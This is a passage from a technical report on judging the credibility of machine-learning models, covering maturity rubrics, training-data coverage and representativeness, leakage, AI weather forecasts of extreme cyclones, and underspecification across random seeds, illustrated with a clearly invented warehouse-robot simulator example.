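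The rubric has stayed in use outside the original interviews. The developers of *SmartChoices* (2023), a service for adding learned components to ordinary software, used it to assess their own system. Companies are also still writing new rubrics. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe one from Booking.com, which has hundreds of machine learning systems in production. It has 25 requirements, and assessors record a gap *g* of 0, 1 or 2 for each. With *N* requirements, the quality score is

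*Q* = 100 (1 − Σ*g* / 2*N*)

This is an average, so a system that met every other requirement but could not beat a simple baseline would lose only 4 points and score 96. Booking.com limits this effect with a separate scale of five maturity levels, on which that system would not reach even level 1. The required level depends on the system's importance to the business. Proofs of concept need level 1, ordinary production systems level 3, and critical ones level 5. A system counts as critical if, for example, it generates more than 1% of yearly revenue.

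Booking.com's scheme comes closest of those here to measuring results. From level 3 upwards, it requires an A/B experiment, in which the company gives the new system to some users and compares their outcomes with those of users who don't get it. This suits a website with millions of visitors, but it is little help for a model that informs a single large decision.

### Scales for data, trust and risk

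*Data Readiness Levels* (Lawrence, 2017) rates only the data, on a scale with three bands. Data start at the bottom of band C as "hearsay data", which somebody believes to exist, and leave the band when the team can legally and technically load them. In band B, analysts check whether the data record what they are supposed to record, including how the collectors handled missing values and whether the sample is biased. Band A concerns whether the data can answer a particular question. The same data could therefore be A1, the top grade, for predicting which customers will leave, but only B1 for predicting who will respond to a special offer. *We Need to Talk About Data* (2021) applies the scale to language processing and also requires reading the levels relative to a task.

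The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, by Hobbs and colleagues from US space and defence organisations, rate technical readiness and human trust on separate scales from 1 to 9. The readiness scale covers how well tests have shown the autonomy to work, how realistic its setting has been, the state of its code, and its fit with operators. The trust scale records who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At first this is only the designer, then a tester, then an operator in increasingly realistic conditions, and at level 9 the whole community of operators. High trust with low readiness suggests overconfidence. In their example, a neural network learns to dock a spacecraft, and the satellite first practises in orbit against a simulated partner on the ground so that it cannot hit anything. The scales still need editing, because the readiness scale's description of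 the code at level 7 repeats the one for level 3, where the algorithms exist only as "early prototypes".

Sandia has published a risk rubric separate from its work on PCMM. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), drew on MLTRL and other sources for it, and rate four areas as high, medium or low risk:

- Representative datasets: whether training and evaluation data match what the system will meet in use.
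- Model evaluation: whether the performance measure fits the mission and others can reproduce the results.
- Deployed model evaluation: whether someone watches for changes in the environment and can update the model.
- Model trust: whether experts have verified its explanations, its outputs carry uncertainty estimates, and it has defences against deliberate attack. Low risk requires all of these, and medium risk any one.

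Smith and colleagues also want an independent team to retrain and evaluate the model in conditions as close as possible to deployment. Such a test gives stronger evidence than the developer's own account because it would expose a result that the developer could not repeat.

### A warehouse simulator with high scores

Suppose a company runs 40 robots in a warehouse and wants to know whether buying 20 more would let it handle the Christmas rush. It trains a network on two years of logs to predict where each robot will be two seconds later, given all the robots' routes. Planners can then simulate an hour of traffic with any number of robots by feeding the network's predictions back into it. The system and all the figures that follow are invented, but Lavin and colleagues name motion planning for warehouse robots as a suitable use of MLTRL.

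The system consists of a data pipeline, a network and a planners' dashboard. The pipeline and the network reach level 8 while the dashboard is still at level 6, so the system is at level 6. The team then finishes the dashboard and shows in the remaining reviews that the network predicts positions to within 10 centimetres, including on logs from a second warehouse and in scenarios with a blocked aisle or a flat battery. The software also meets all its written requirements for speed and reliability. Once the planners use it routinely and the team monitors it, all three parts and the system as a whole are at level 9.

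The ML Test Score is high too.

| Group | Automated tests | Manual tests | Not run | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The minimum is 4.5, which Google's table describes as "appropriate for mission-critical systems".

The warehouse ships 600 orders an hour with 40 robots, and the simulator predicts that it would ship 900 with 60. After the company buys the extra robots, the robots block one another at the crossings and output reaches only 650, so the forecast was too high by more than a third. When there were 40 robots, the aisles rarely filled up, so the logs used to train the network contained few jams and it learned that robots nearly always keep moving.

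The team completed both assessments honestly. It had checked the error for each aisle and each shift, but not for a fleet of 60, because no such data existed. It also left out the model test that checks whether offline error correlates with the result people care about, which here is orders shipped. Google's teams can run that test by giving some users a deliberately worse model, but a warehouse can't easily do the same with robots it hasn't bought. Leaving the test out lowered the score by one point.

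A strict MLTRL panel could have prevented the mistake. Lavin and colleagues require explicit tests when a team moves a model or algorithm from a simulator into the real world, and a reviewer might have extended that rule to the purchase. The critical scenarios at level 7 could also have included a crowded floor. But under MLTRL the team writes its own requirements, and this team's requirements were about positions two seconds ahead.

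Some of the simpler schemes do better here. On Lawrence's scale, the logs are A1 for predicting today's traffic but not for predicting the traffic of 60 robots. Sandia's risk rubric lists data that do not represent the deployed environment as a high risk. Either scheme would have revealed the problem to an assessor who knew what the simulator was for, but not the size of the error. To measure that, the company needed validation in PCMM's sense. It could have rented ten robots for a week and compared the orders shipped with the forecast.

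| Scheme | What earns a better grade | Where prediction error comes in |
|---|---|---|
| MLTRL | Passing reviews with more realistic data and better software | In requirements the team writes |
| ML Test Score | Running more tests, preferably automatically | In a few of the 28 tests, with limits the team sets |
| Booking.com's framework | Meeting more of the 25 requirements | Comparison with a simple baseline; A/B experiments |
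| Data readiness levels | Access to the data, then their faithfulness, then their fit to a task | Nowhere directly |
| Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels | More realistic tests; acceptance by more people | In performance measures the developers choose |
| Sandia's risk rubric | Representative data, reproducible evaluation, monitoring and trust measures | In evaluation criteria, without a set limit |

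### Do higher scores go with fewer failures?

A low score might still be a useful warning if poorly scored systems failed more often, but no public study appears to have tested this. Breck and colleagues could have started with their scores for 36 systems, but they published how often teams ran each test, not how often the systems failed. They did find that their interpretation of the scores generally agreed with other opinions of some of Google's systems. This shows that the rubric matches what engineers already believed, and those engineers may have been judging by the same signs of good practice.

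In one of the case histories from Lavin and colleagues, a system for finding defects in metal surfaces behaved differently from site to site, which upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team added a check for this to its automatic tests. Lavin and colleagues say the planned return from level 9 to level 4 helped, which is plausible, but they designed the framework themselves, and there is no similar project without MLTRL for comparison. Lawrence is more cautious about his own scale. He says its usefulness is difficult to quantify and offers anecdotes instead, including one about a data-cleaning job that he had planned to do in some idle weekend hours and that took about six working days.

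Castelli and colleagues present trends in quality and business results from Booking.com's adoption of their framework. Such results could justify the effort to a company, but improvement over time would not by itself show that the score predicts failures, because a company that introduces a quality programme is probably changing other things too. A better test would score many systems before release, hide the scores from the people who record incidents, and then compare failure rates among systems of similar difficulty.

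Medical reviewers have used readiness levels to describe how close research is to the clinic. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* rates published studies using readiness levels adapted for machine learning, and describes the levels as "independent of scientific quality". *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* adapts NASA's scale but also records six other properties, including external validation, which is whether anyone tested the model on another task, dataset or site. A model in that review can therefore have a high readiness level and a "none" for external validation.

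## What evidence about training data makes a model more credible?

Evidence about training data can support claims about provenance, coverage, and representativeness. Provenance is where the data came from and what people did to them before training. Coverage is the range of conditions the data span. Representativeness means that each condition appears in the data about as often as it will in use. Sandia's data representation element covers only whether the data represent the population of interest, so assessors have to separate the three claims themselves.

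A dataset can have good provenance and coverage but still not match the conditions in which the model will be used. Suppose a company trains a driving model on footage that is 2% night driving, then sells the model to a taxi service that does 30% of its driving at night. The company can trace every clip to a camera, and the footage includes night driving, so provenance and coverage look fine. But if the model gets 1% of daytime clips and 10% of night clips wrong, its error rate will be about 1.2% on a test set with the same mix as the training data and 3.7% on the taxi service's driving.

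### Where the data came from

The usual evidence for provenance is documentation. The best-known template is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they advise against.

An assessor can test these answers by picking some records, tracing them back to the original instrument and repeating the processing. Smith and colleagues also want to know the chain of custody, or everywhere the data have been, because an attacker can poison a training set. In one attack they describe, a classifier trained on poisoned data mistakes a stop sign for a different sign whenever the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. Checks on coverage and frequencies would probably miss the doctored images, which may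 be too few to change either noticeably.

Training data can be well documented and still biased. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a well-documented reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* They tested two models whose developers had trained them on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on the starting conditions of Europe's operational forecasts, which contain stronger cyclones. The models still forecast intensities close to ERA5's. The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it gives assessors a reason to ask about every stage of training, because someone who buys a pretrained model and documents only the fine-tuning data may omit the data that most influences its forecasts.

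The origin of the test data matters too. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) re-examined several models' forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the models' ranking.

### Whether the frequencies match

To check representativeness, assessors need a sample from the place where the model will work. Smith and colleagues recommend statistical tests of whether the features in the training data follow a similar distribution to those in the deployment environment. Statisticians call these two-sample tests. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, takes a single feature and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

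*D* = max |*F*_training(*x*) − *F*_deployment(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of a sample at or below *x*. At the usual 5% significance level, two samples of size *n* differ significantly if *D* exceeds about 1.36 √(2/*n*). With 50 records in each sample, the threshold is 0.27, so the test can pass data in which a quarter of the cases have shifted. With a million records in each, the threshold is 0.002, and the test will fail data over differences that have no practical effect. A pass or a fail therefore means little unless the assessor also reports *D* and says how large a difference would matter.

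Testing one feature at a time can also miss a new combination of features. The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 had no precedent there in the training data of the leading AI weather models. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the northward wind and the humidity had each been as high in that area before, but not at the same time. Together they carried an unprecedented amount of moisture towards the city, which separate tests on wind and humidity would have missed.

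One way to check whether training data resemble deployment data is to train a classifier to tell their records apart using all the features at once. If it does no better than the 50% expected from guessing, the two sets look alike. But this test is weak at detecting differences in rare events. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure that Chalumeau and colleagues cite. If a training set had no cyclone points but otherwise matched the deployment data, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.25% of the time.

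Representativeness also conflicts with coverage, since a dataset with realistic frequencies contains very few examples of the rare conditions that safety engineers worry about most. A team that knows how often each condition occurs in use can solve this problem by collecting extra rare cases and then weighting the errors by those frequencies, as in the taxi calculation.

### Which conditions the data span

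Coverage is well defined only once someone has written down the conditions the data should cover. Engineers call this list the operational design domain. It might include the range of altitudes and speeds for an aircraft system, or the weather and road types for a car.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, uses "learning assurance" to mean the evidence it wants about how developers trained a model. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning anticipates "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", to the necessary level of completeness and representativeness. The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions the system is designed to operate in. EASA has found this requirement hard to make concrete. From 2022 to 2024, it ran a €1.475 million research project on means of compliance, whose first task was data completeness and representativeness. *Formulating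 a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes the guidelines as under development and says developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain.

For cars, the current document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its clause on data includes a dataset life cycle and a dataset safety analysis. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm apply these ideas to perception systems. They identify hazards that shortcomings in the data could cause, then set requirements for the dataset to address them. Starting from hazards helps a team decide which footage to collect first, but only for hazards that someone has thought of.

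EASA's wording suggests more exhaustive coverage, which soon becomes impossible as factors are added. Ten factors, such as rain, light, road type and traffic density, with five settings each, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A million records could cover at most about a tenth of these, and real records would cover fewer because they cluster heavily around ordinary conditions.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, show what happens with real numbers. They work at the German Aerospace Center, and their example is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has only five variables:

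- height difference, in 100 bins
- the aircraft's own vertical speed, in 32
- the intruder's vertical speed, in 32
- seconds until the closest approach, in 60
- the previous advice, with 9 possible values

Multiplying these together gives 55,296,000 cells. The team reduced this to 192,000 by holding the intruder's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advice. Its existing dataset had 1.97 million rows, but they covered only 6,455 of those cells, or 3.36%.

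Next the team removed cells that physics makes irrelevant. The aircraft can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 533 feet in ten seconds, so an intruder more than 633 feet above or below with ten seconds left can't come within the 100-foot danger threshold. This rule and another that removes cells where the aircraft are already moving apart cut the total to 76,416. The dataset covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

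The low percentage is unsurprising because nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, and the method produces a useful list of what to simulate next. But physics accounts for only a small part of the reduction. Fixing two variables had already removed 99.7% of the cells, so even full coverage of the rest would give no evidence about intruders that are climbing or descending. Stefani and colleagues also count a cell as covered if it contains a single data point, whether or not the model gives the right advice there. They call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

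A more modest target is to cover every pair of settings. Ten factors with five settings each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, so there are 1,125 combinations to check instead of 9.8 million. A table of wind against humidity would have shown that the Dubai combination was missing. An assessor can finish this check, though it misses gaps that appear only when three or more factors coincide.

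### Training a weather model without the strongest cyclones

Empty cells in a coverage table matter only if a model fails there. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by deliberately creating a gap in the training data. They trained FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They trained five models on each version, starting from different random weights, for a total of 25.

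The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed training samples with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 3 and above. They then asked the models to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, all of which fell below 970 hPa. Each storm had 51 slightly different starting conditions, and each version of the training data produced 20 × 5 × 51 = 5,100 forecasts.

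| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | The quarter of the samples that contained them | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Samples with strong cyclones in that ocean basin | Much better there than with no strong cyclones at all; matches the full data for 3 of 13 storms |
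| None in the North Atlantic | Samples with strong cyclones in that basin | Much better there than with no strong cyclones at all |

The random version, which served as the control, lost as much data as the version without strong cyclones, but its forecasts hardly suffered. The failure therefore came from which samples were missing, not how many. When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in the reduced training set, the models trained without strong cyclones weakened it towards the range they had trained on. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the pressure in every forecast from these models stayed above 980 hPa, while in nearly all those from the full and random versions it fell below 970 hPa.

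Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The full, random and no-strong-cyclone versions had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the strong storms about equally well.

A simple coverage table could have hidden a serious gap or exaggerated a less serious one. Pressures below 988 hPa were common in the reduced training set because winter storms outside the tropics also reach them. A check on the worldwide range of pressure would have found no gap, but those storms did not help because they get their energy differently. A table with a row for strong Atlantic cyclones would have shown an empty cell for the models trained without them, yet those models did fairly well by learning from the Pacific. The cells should separate different physical processes, so someone who understands the system has to choose them.

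The Dubai storm fits this pattern. Rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, against a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data included similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned from those. They found no evidence of learning from weaker local storms. This is less certain than the cyclone result because retraining such large models from scratch was too expensive, so the team relied on fine-tuning and diagnostics. Having similar storms in the training data was also not enough for a third model, FuXi, which forecast less than 33 mm.

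Researchers disagree about whether AI weather models newer than FourCastNet can extrapolate beyond their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that issue a single forecast did worse than a leading physics-based model on local records for heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, and Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models can't extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues object that even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would show this pattern, because the test selects days that turned out to be extreme. They tested four newer AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and these beat the leading physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every margin and lead time. *Probabilistic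 AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the same for heat but does not rule out limits beyond the training data.

Given these results, we can't assume that every AI model fails when the weather breaks a local record. But they don't overturn the cyclone experiment, because nobody removed a whole class of event from the newer systems' training data, and a local record may resemble weather that has happened elsewhere. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the best new system predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but still made the peak winds too weak. More suitable training data may fix this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual global data. That system forecast intensity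 better than a specialised regional model did.

### Leakage between training and test data

All these comparisons assume that the test events played no part in training. Leakage, where information from the test set gets into training, makes a model look better than it is.

The standard survey is *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reran studies that had claimed large gains from machine learning in predicting civil wars. In one, the original team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. In 2024 they and 17 other researchers published REFORMS,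 a checklist of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning, some of them about leakage.

Random splitting is a common cause of leakage between training and test data. The weather at noon closely resembles the weather at six that morning, so if a team assigns individual samples to training and test sets at random, nearly every test sample will have a near-duplicate in training. Weather researchers therefore split their data by year. Smith and colleagues tell assessors to review how a team divided its data for biases in time and space.

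Leakage can also come in through the targets a model is trained to predict. During fine-tuning, FourCastNet learns to predict the next two time steps, so a strong cyclone also appears in the targets of the two samples before it. Sun and colleagues deleted those samples along with the one containing the cyclone.

Nobody can rule out leakage in a pretrained model without good provenance records. Van Velthoven and colleagues chose 2022 as their test year because the training data for all four AI systems ended before then, and they note that few forecast archives and public models allow such a comparison. If a developer won't disclose the training period, the only safe test uses events from after the model's release.

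### Simulated and AI-generated data

Developers often fill gaps in coverage with artificial data. The credibility of such data depends on whatever generated them, as the triangle inequality makes clear:

|model − reality| ≤ |model − generator| + |generator − reality|

If a network reproduces a simulation to within 2 units and the simulation is within 10 units of reality, the network could be wrong by as much as 12. Training on more simulated data can reduce the network's 2-unit error but not the simulation's 10-unit error. The glacier network described at the beginning inherits the errors of the shallow-shelf approximation. Weather models trained on ERA5 also inherit simulation errors, because ERA5 is partly the output of a simulation.

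The generator also has to be credible in conditions where real data are missing, which is where people have had the least chance to check it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the initial weather that turned Hurricane Fiona (2022) into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The artificial storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest such storms could serve as training data, among other uses. But a developer who used them would be trusting the weather model at an intensity that Sandy never reached.

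Sun and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that generative AI could produce physically realistic extremes beyond its training data, and that models trained repeatedly on their own output can degrade (model collapse). They consider storms from physics-based models more promising, although it isn't yet clear how to insert one into a realistic global weather map without causing unphysical forecasts.

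It would make sense to rate artificial data no higher than its generator is rated for the same conditions. PCMM's cap on validation scores works similarly. For example, data from a simulator with good validation only for ordinary traffic could be rated at a high level for ordinary traffic and at level 0 for multi-car pile-ups.

### A possible four-level data element

An assessor could fill in the missing levels of Sandia's data element by keeping PCMM's scale and rating each of the three claims separately for one stated context of use.

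| Level | Provenance | Coverage | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sources unknown or undocumented | No defined domain | No comparison with conditions in use |
| 1 | Written record of sources and processing | Range of each factor checked on its own | Features compared one at a time with a sample from use |
| 2 | Records traceable through every training stage, including pretraining; generators rated; splits checked for leakage | Important combinations counted, with a list of gaps and a reason for each exclusion | Features compared jointly; errors weighted by frequency in use |
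| 3 | Independent reviewers repeat the processing and compare samples with other measurements | Withholding experiments measure the error in conditions the data lack | Independent reviewers confirm the match on fresh data from use |

As in the ML Test Score, the overall level would be the lowest of the three. For a world model, coverage would also include a check for actions missing from its data.

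Documentation can be complete even when the data are wrong for the use. ERA5 is a good source for predicting a cyclone's path but a poor one for an insurer who needs its peak wind, and its documentation is the same for both. It helps to tie the levels to a context of use, as Lawrence's data readiness levels do, but an assessor still has to notice the mismatch, and only level 3 requires the team to produce a result that could prove the team wrong.

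Reaching that level takes a lot of computing. Each of the 25 FourCastNet models took about a week to train on four processors, roughly 700 processor-days in total, and far larger models are now common. Smaller teams may find it easier. The warehouse company in the earlier example could have trained its network only on hours when no more than 30 robots were moving, then used it to forecast the hours with 40. If the forecasts had missed the extra delays, the planners would have had good reason not to trust the figure for 60. Accurate forecasts would have been weaker evidence in the figure's favor, because serious jams might begin only above 40.

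## What replaces code and solution verification for a trained model?

Nothing fully replaces code and solution verification for a trained model. A team can train the model several times under slightly different conditions and measure how much the results vary, but theory rarely supplies a correct value to compare them with.

### Both checks on an ordinary solver

Engineers know the earlier check with a made-up solution as the method of manufactured solutions. Take the equation *u″* = *f* on the interval from 0 to 1, with *u* = 0 at both ends. If the analyst picks *u* = sin(π*x*), differentiating twice gives *f* = −π² sin(π*x*). She gives this *f* to the program and compares the output with sin(π*x*). A standard second-order method has a largest error of 0.00827 with cells of width 0.1, and 0.00206 with cells half as wide. The observed order of convergence is

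*p* = ln(*e₁*/*e₂*) / ln(*r*) = ln(0.00827/0.00206) / ln 2 ≈ 2.0

where *e₁* and *e₂* are the errors on the coarse and fine meshes and *r* is the ratio of the cell widths. Theory also gives 2, so the code passes.

Real tests can give mixed results, as *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) shows for a conventional flow solver. With one made-up flow, the observed order of accuracy was −0.06, meaning the errors grew slightly as the mesh got finer. Another version of the test gave 1.99. Both numbers are informative only because the method's theoretical order is 2.

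For a real problem the exact answer is unknown, so the analyst compares runs on different meshes. Suppose a program computes a drag of 36.8, 32.0 and 30.8 newtons on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last. The differences are 4.8 and 1.2, and their ratio is 4, so the order is again 2. Richardson extrapolation then gives an estimate of the exact solution that is another 1.2/(2² − 1) = 0.4 newtons lower, at 30.4.

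A mesh study of this sort shows that a program converges, but not that it is solving the right problem. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) put five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct program that computes the electrical impedance of heart tissue and blood around an electrode. All five versions converged smoothly and would have passed, including one whose answer was too small by a factor of more than 200. Losing this check is a real loss for learned models, but the check never gave engineers complete protection.

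### Why networks resist these checks

A network has no equivalent of halving the mesh, and theory rarely predicts how fast its error should fall. A team could widen the layers, add layers, collect more data or train for longer, and sometimes it helps to do the opposite of what mesh refinement would suggest. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Data-Driven Turbulence Modeling in Compressible Fluid Flows*, Balakrishnan, Rider and colleagues improved convergence by narrowing their network. They also stopped their correction loop after ten rounds, before it had fully converged.

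Training also makes verification harder because a network's error surface has many valleys and flat stretches, so the result depends on where training starts. Fitting a polynomial by least squares, by contrast, is a convex problem with one lowest point, which a computer can find to machine precision. Jakeman and colleagues consider verification against a theoretical convergence rate feasible only for certain learned models with the necessary theory, such as Gaussian processes and polynomial chaos expansions.

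Part of code and solution verification still applies when a network solves a known equation. *Deep Learning for Singular PDEs* (2026) tests a neural solver on a manufactured problem, which gives the solver's true error on that problem but not its convergence rate. The manufactured problem lacks the singularity that makes the original problem hard, so this test can only supplement tests on the original. Analysts can also verify the conventional software that produces the training examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) did this for a collection of solvers intended for training a language model, and found an observed order of accuracy of 2.00 for flow through a porous material.

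### Three sources of error and a test for each

Without a convergence rate, a team can still ask where a model's error comes from. Let *R*(*f*) be the average error of a predictor *f* on data like the training data. Call the best possible predictor *f*\*, the best one this network could represent *f_F*, the one that fits the available data best *f_n*, and the one that training actually returned *f̂*. Then

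*R*(*f̂*) − *R*(*f*\*) = [*R*(*f_F*) − *R*(*f*\*)] + [*R*(*f_n*) − *R*(*f_F*)] + [*R*(*f̂*) − *R*(*f_n*)]

The brackets contain, in order, the approximation error, the sampling error and the optimization error. Nobody can compute them separately for a real network, because *f*\*, *f_F* and *f_n* are all unknown. But each error has a test that affects mostly that error. The test for optimization error uses the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

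| Error | Cause | Test | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The network can't represent the true relationship | Train smaller and larger versions | Size also affects how much data the network needs and how well it trains |
| Sampling | Training data are finite and noisy | Retrain on different samples of data | Resampling one dataset can't supply conditions it lacks |
| Optimization | Training ends short of the best fit | Retrain with different seeds | All runs may end equally far short |

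Jakeman and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure for the team building the model. For code verification, the team uses simple problems with known answers and measures the error on held-out data while varying the training sample, the seed and the initial guess. It also increases the model's size and the amount of data. For solution verification, it repeats the tests on realistic benchmarks, such as the MISMIP cases that ice-sheet modellers share. If a full study is impractical, the team should concentrate on the model size and amount of data it intends to deploy. Jakeman and colleagues consider the usual practice of reporting a single score on held-out data insufficient because it doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a larger model.

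The procedure still has no pass mark. A second-order solver with an observed order of 1.5 has a problem that someone must explain. But if a network's error varies by 5% between seeds, the team has to decide from the context of use whether that is excellent or terrible.

### Recovering known parameters

Jakeman and colleagues also suggest a test that resembles a manufactured solution. Modelers give a model random parameters, use it to generate artificial data, train a fresh copy on those data, and check whether training recovers the original parameters or predictions. Acquesta's epidemic study, described earlier, used this approach, and training failed only when the data consisted of the final number of recovered people.

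The standard epidemic equations, without her quarantine network, show why the final number is so uninformative. They have two parameters, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* a person stays infectious. When an outbreak starts from a few cases, the share of people it eventually infects depends only on the product *βD*. That share is about 80% whether *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 or *β* = 0.2 and *D* = 10, but the epidemic takes twice as long in the second case.

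D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that case counts from early in an epidemic determine only the growth rate, *β* − 1/*D*. For example, *β* = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.6 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 10% a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and 1.5% in the second. The final count would resolve the ambiguity because it determines *βD*, and the growth rate equals (*βD* − 1)/*D*, so the two together give *β* and *D*. A recovery test can show a team which observations it needs before it collects them.

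For large networks, the team has to compare predictions rather than weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer changes the weights without changing the output. The test also favors the model, because the artificial data come from a system with exactly the model's form, which no real epidemic has.

### Underspecification

Most networks are in the same position as the epidemic forecaster with early data. Their training pipelines are underspecified, meaning that the same pipeline could have produced many equally good models. D'Amour et al. tested how common this is in practice.

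They trained the same model repeatedly, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary test data. Then they gave every copy the same stress tests. Some measured performance on separate subgroups, others used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and others checked whether small edits to an input changed the output when they shouldn't.

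| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying photographs (BiT, a larger model) | 30 | 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Low contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Detecting eye disease | 10 | Little variation | Significantly more variation on a type of camera absent from training |
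| Classifying skin conditions | 10 | Little variation | More variation within some skin types, partly explained by small samples |
| Rating how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Predicting kidney injury | 15 | Scores of 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower and more scattered after changes to the time of day and the set of lab tests |
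| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000 | Similar errors on British patients | Far more variation on other patients |

Choosing the copy with the best test score would hardly have helped. For the genetic models, the rank correlation between performance on British patients and performance on the other patients was only 0.135. For the image models, the correlations between test scores and performance on corrupted images were too weak to distinguish from zero.

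Underspecification is different from a lack of data, although both cause failures in new conditions. When a pipeline is underspecified, the training data don't determine how the model behaves in those conditions, so its behaviour depends on the random seed. In the cyclone experiment described earlier, the models trained without strong storms all forecast Hurricane Lee too weak, whatever their seed, because the training data led them all to the same mistake. An assessor who retrains a model and gets different answers has therefore found a problem, but can't rule one out just because the answers match.

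The evidence is uneven. D'Amour and colleagues call their skin result exploratory, and ResNet-50's accuracy varied by only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and angles. But they mostly changed only the seed. Teams also make arbitrary choices about step sizes, initialization schemes and much else, so the true range of equally good models is probably wider than their results show.

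Their remedy is to add requirements until the acceptable models agree on what matters. This need not reduce accuracy. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without timestamps did as well on the ordinary test set, and it couldn't rely on the hour when a nurse drew blood. They warn against simply averaging the copies, because the average would include those that generalize badly.

### Five warehouse networks

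The warehouse company from the earlier example could have found its problem by retraining. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it trains its network five times on the same logs with different seeds, and that the first run is the one it used.

| Seed | Test error, cm | Forecast with 40 robots, orders per hour | Forecast with 60 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 603 | 900 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 597 | 640 |
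| 3 | 9.9 | 601 | 780 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 605 | 870 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 598 | 700 |

Across seeds, the standard deviation of the test error is about 1% of its mean, compared with 14% for the 60-robot forecast. When a robot is stuck behind another at a crossing, some networks predict that it waits and others that it creeps through. If one test sample in a thousand shows this situation, misplacing the robot by 50 centimetres every time adds only 0.05 centimetres to a network's average error, which is less than the difference between seeds. With 60 robots the situation is common, and to simulate an hour the planners feed the network's predictions back into it 1,800 times.

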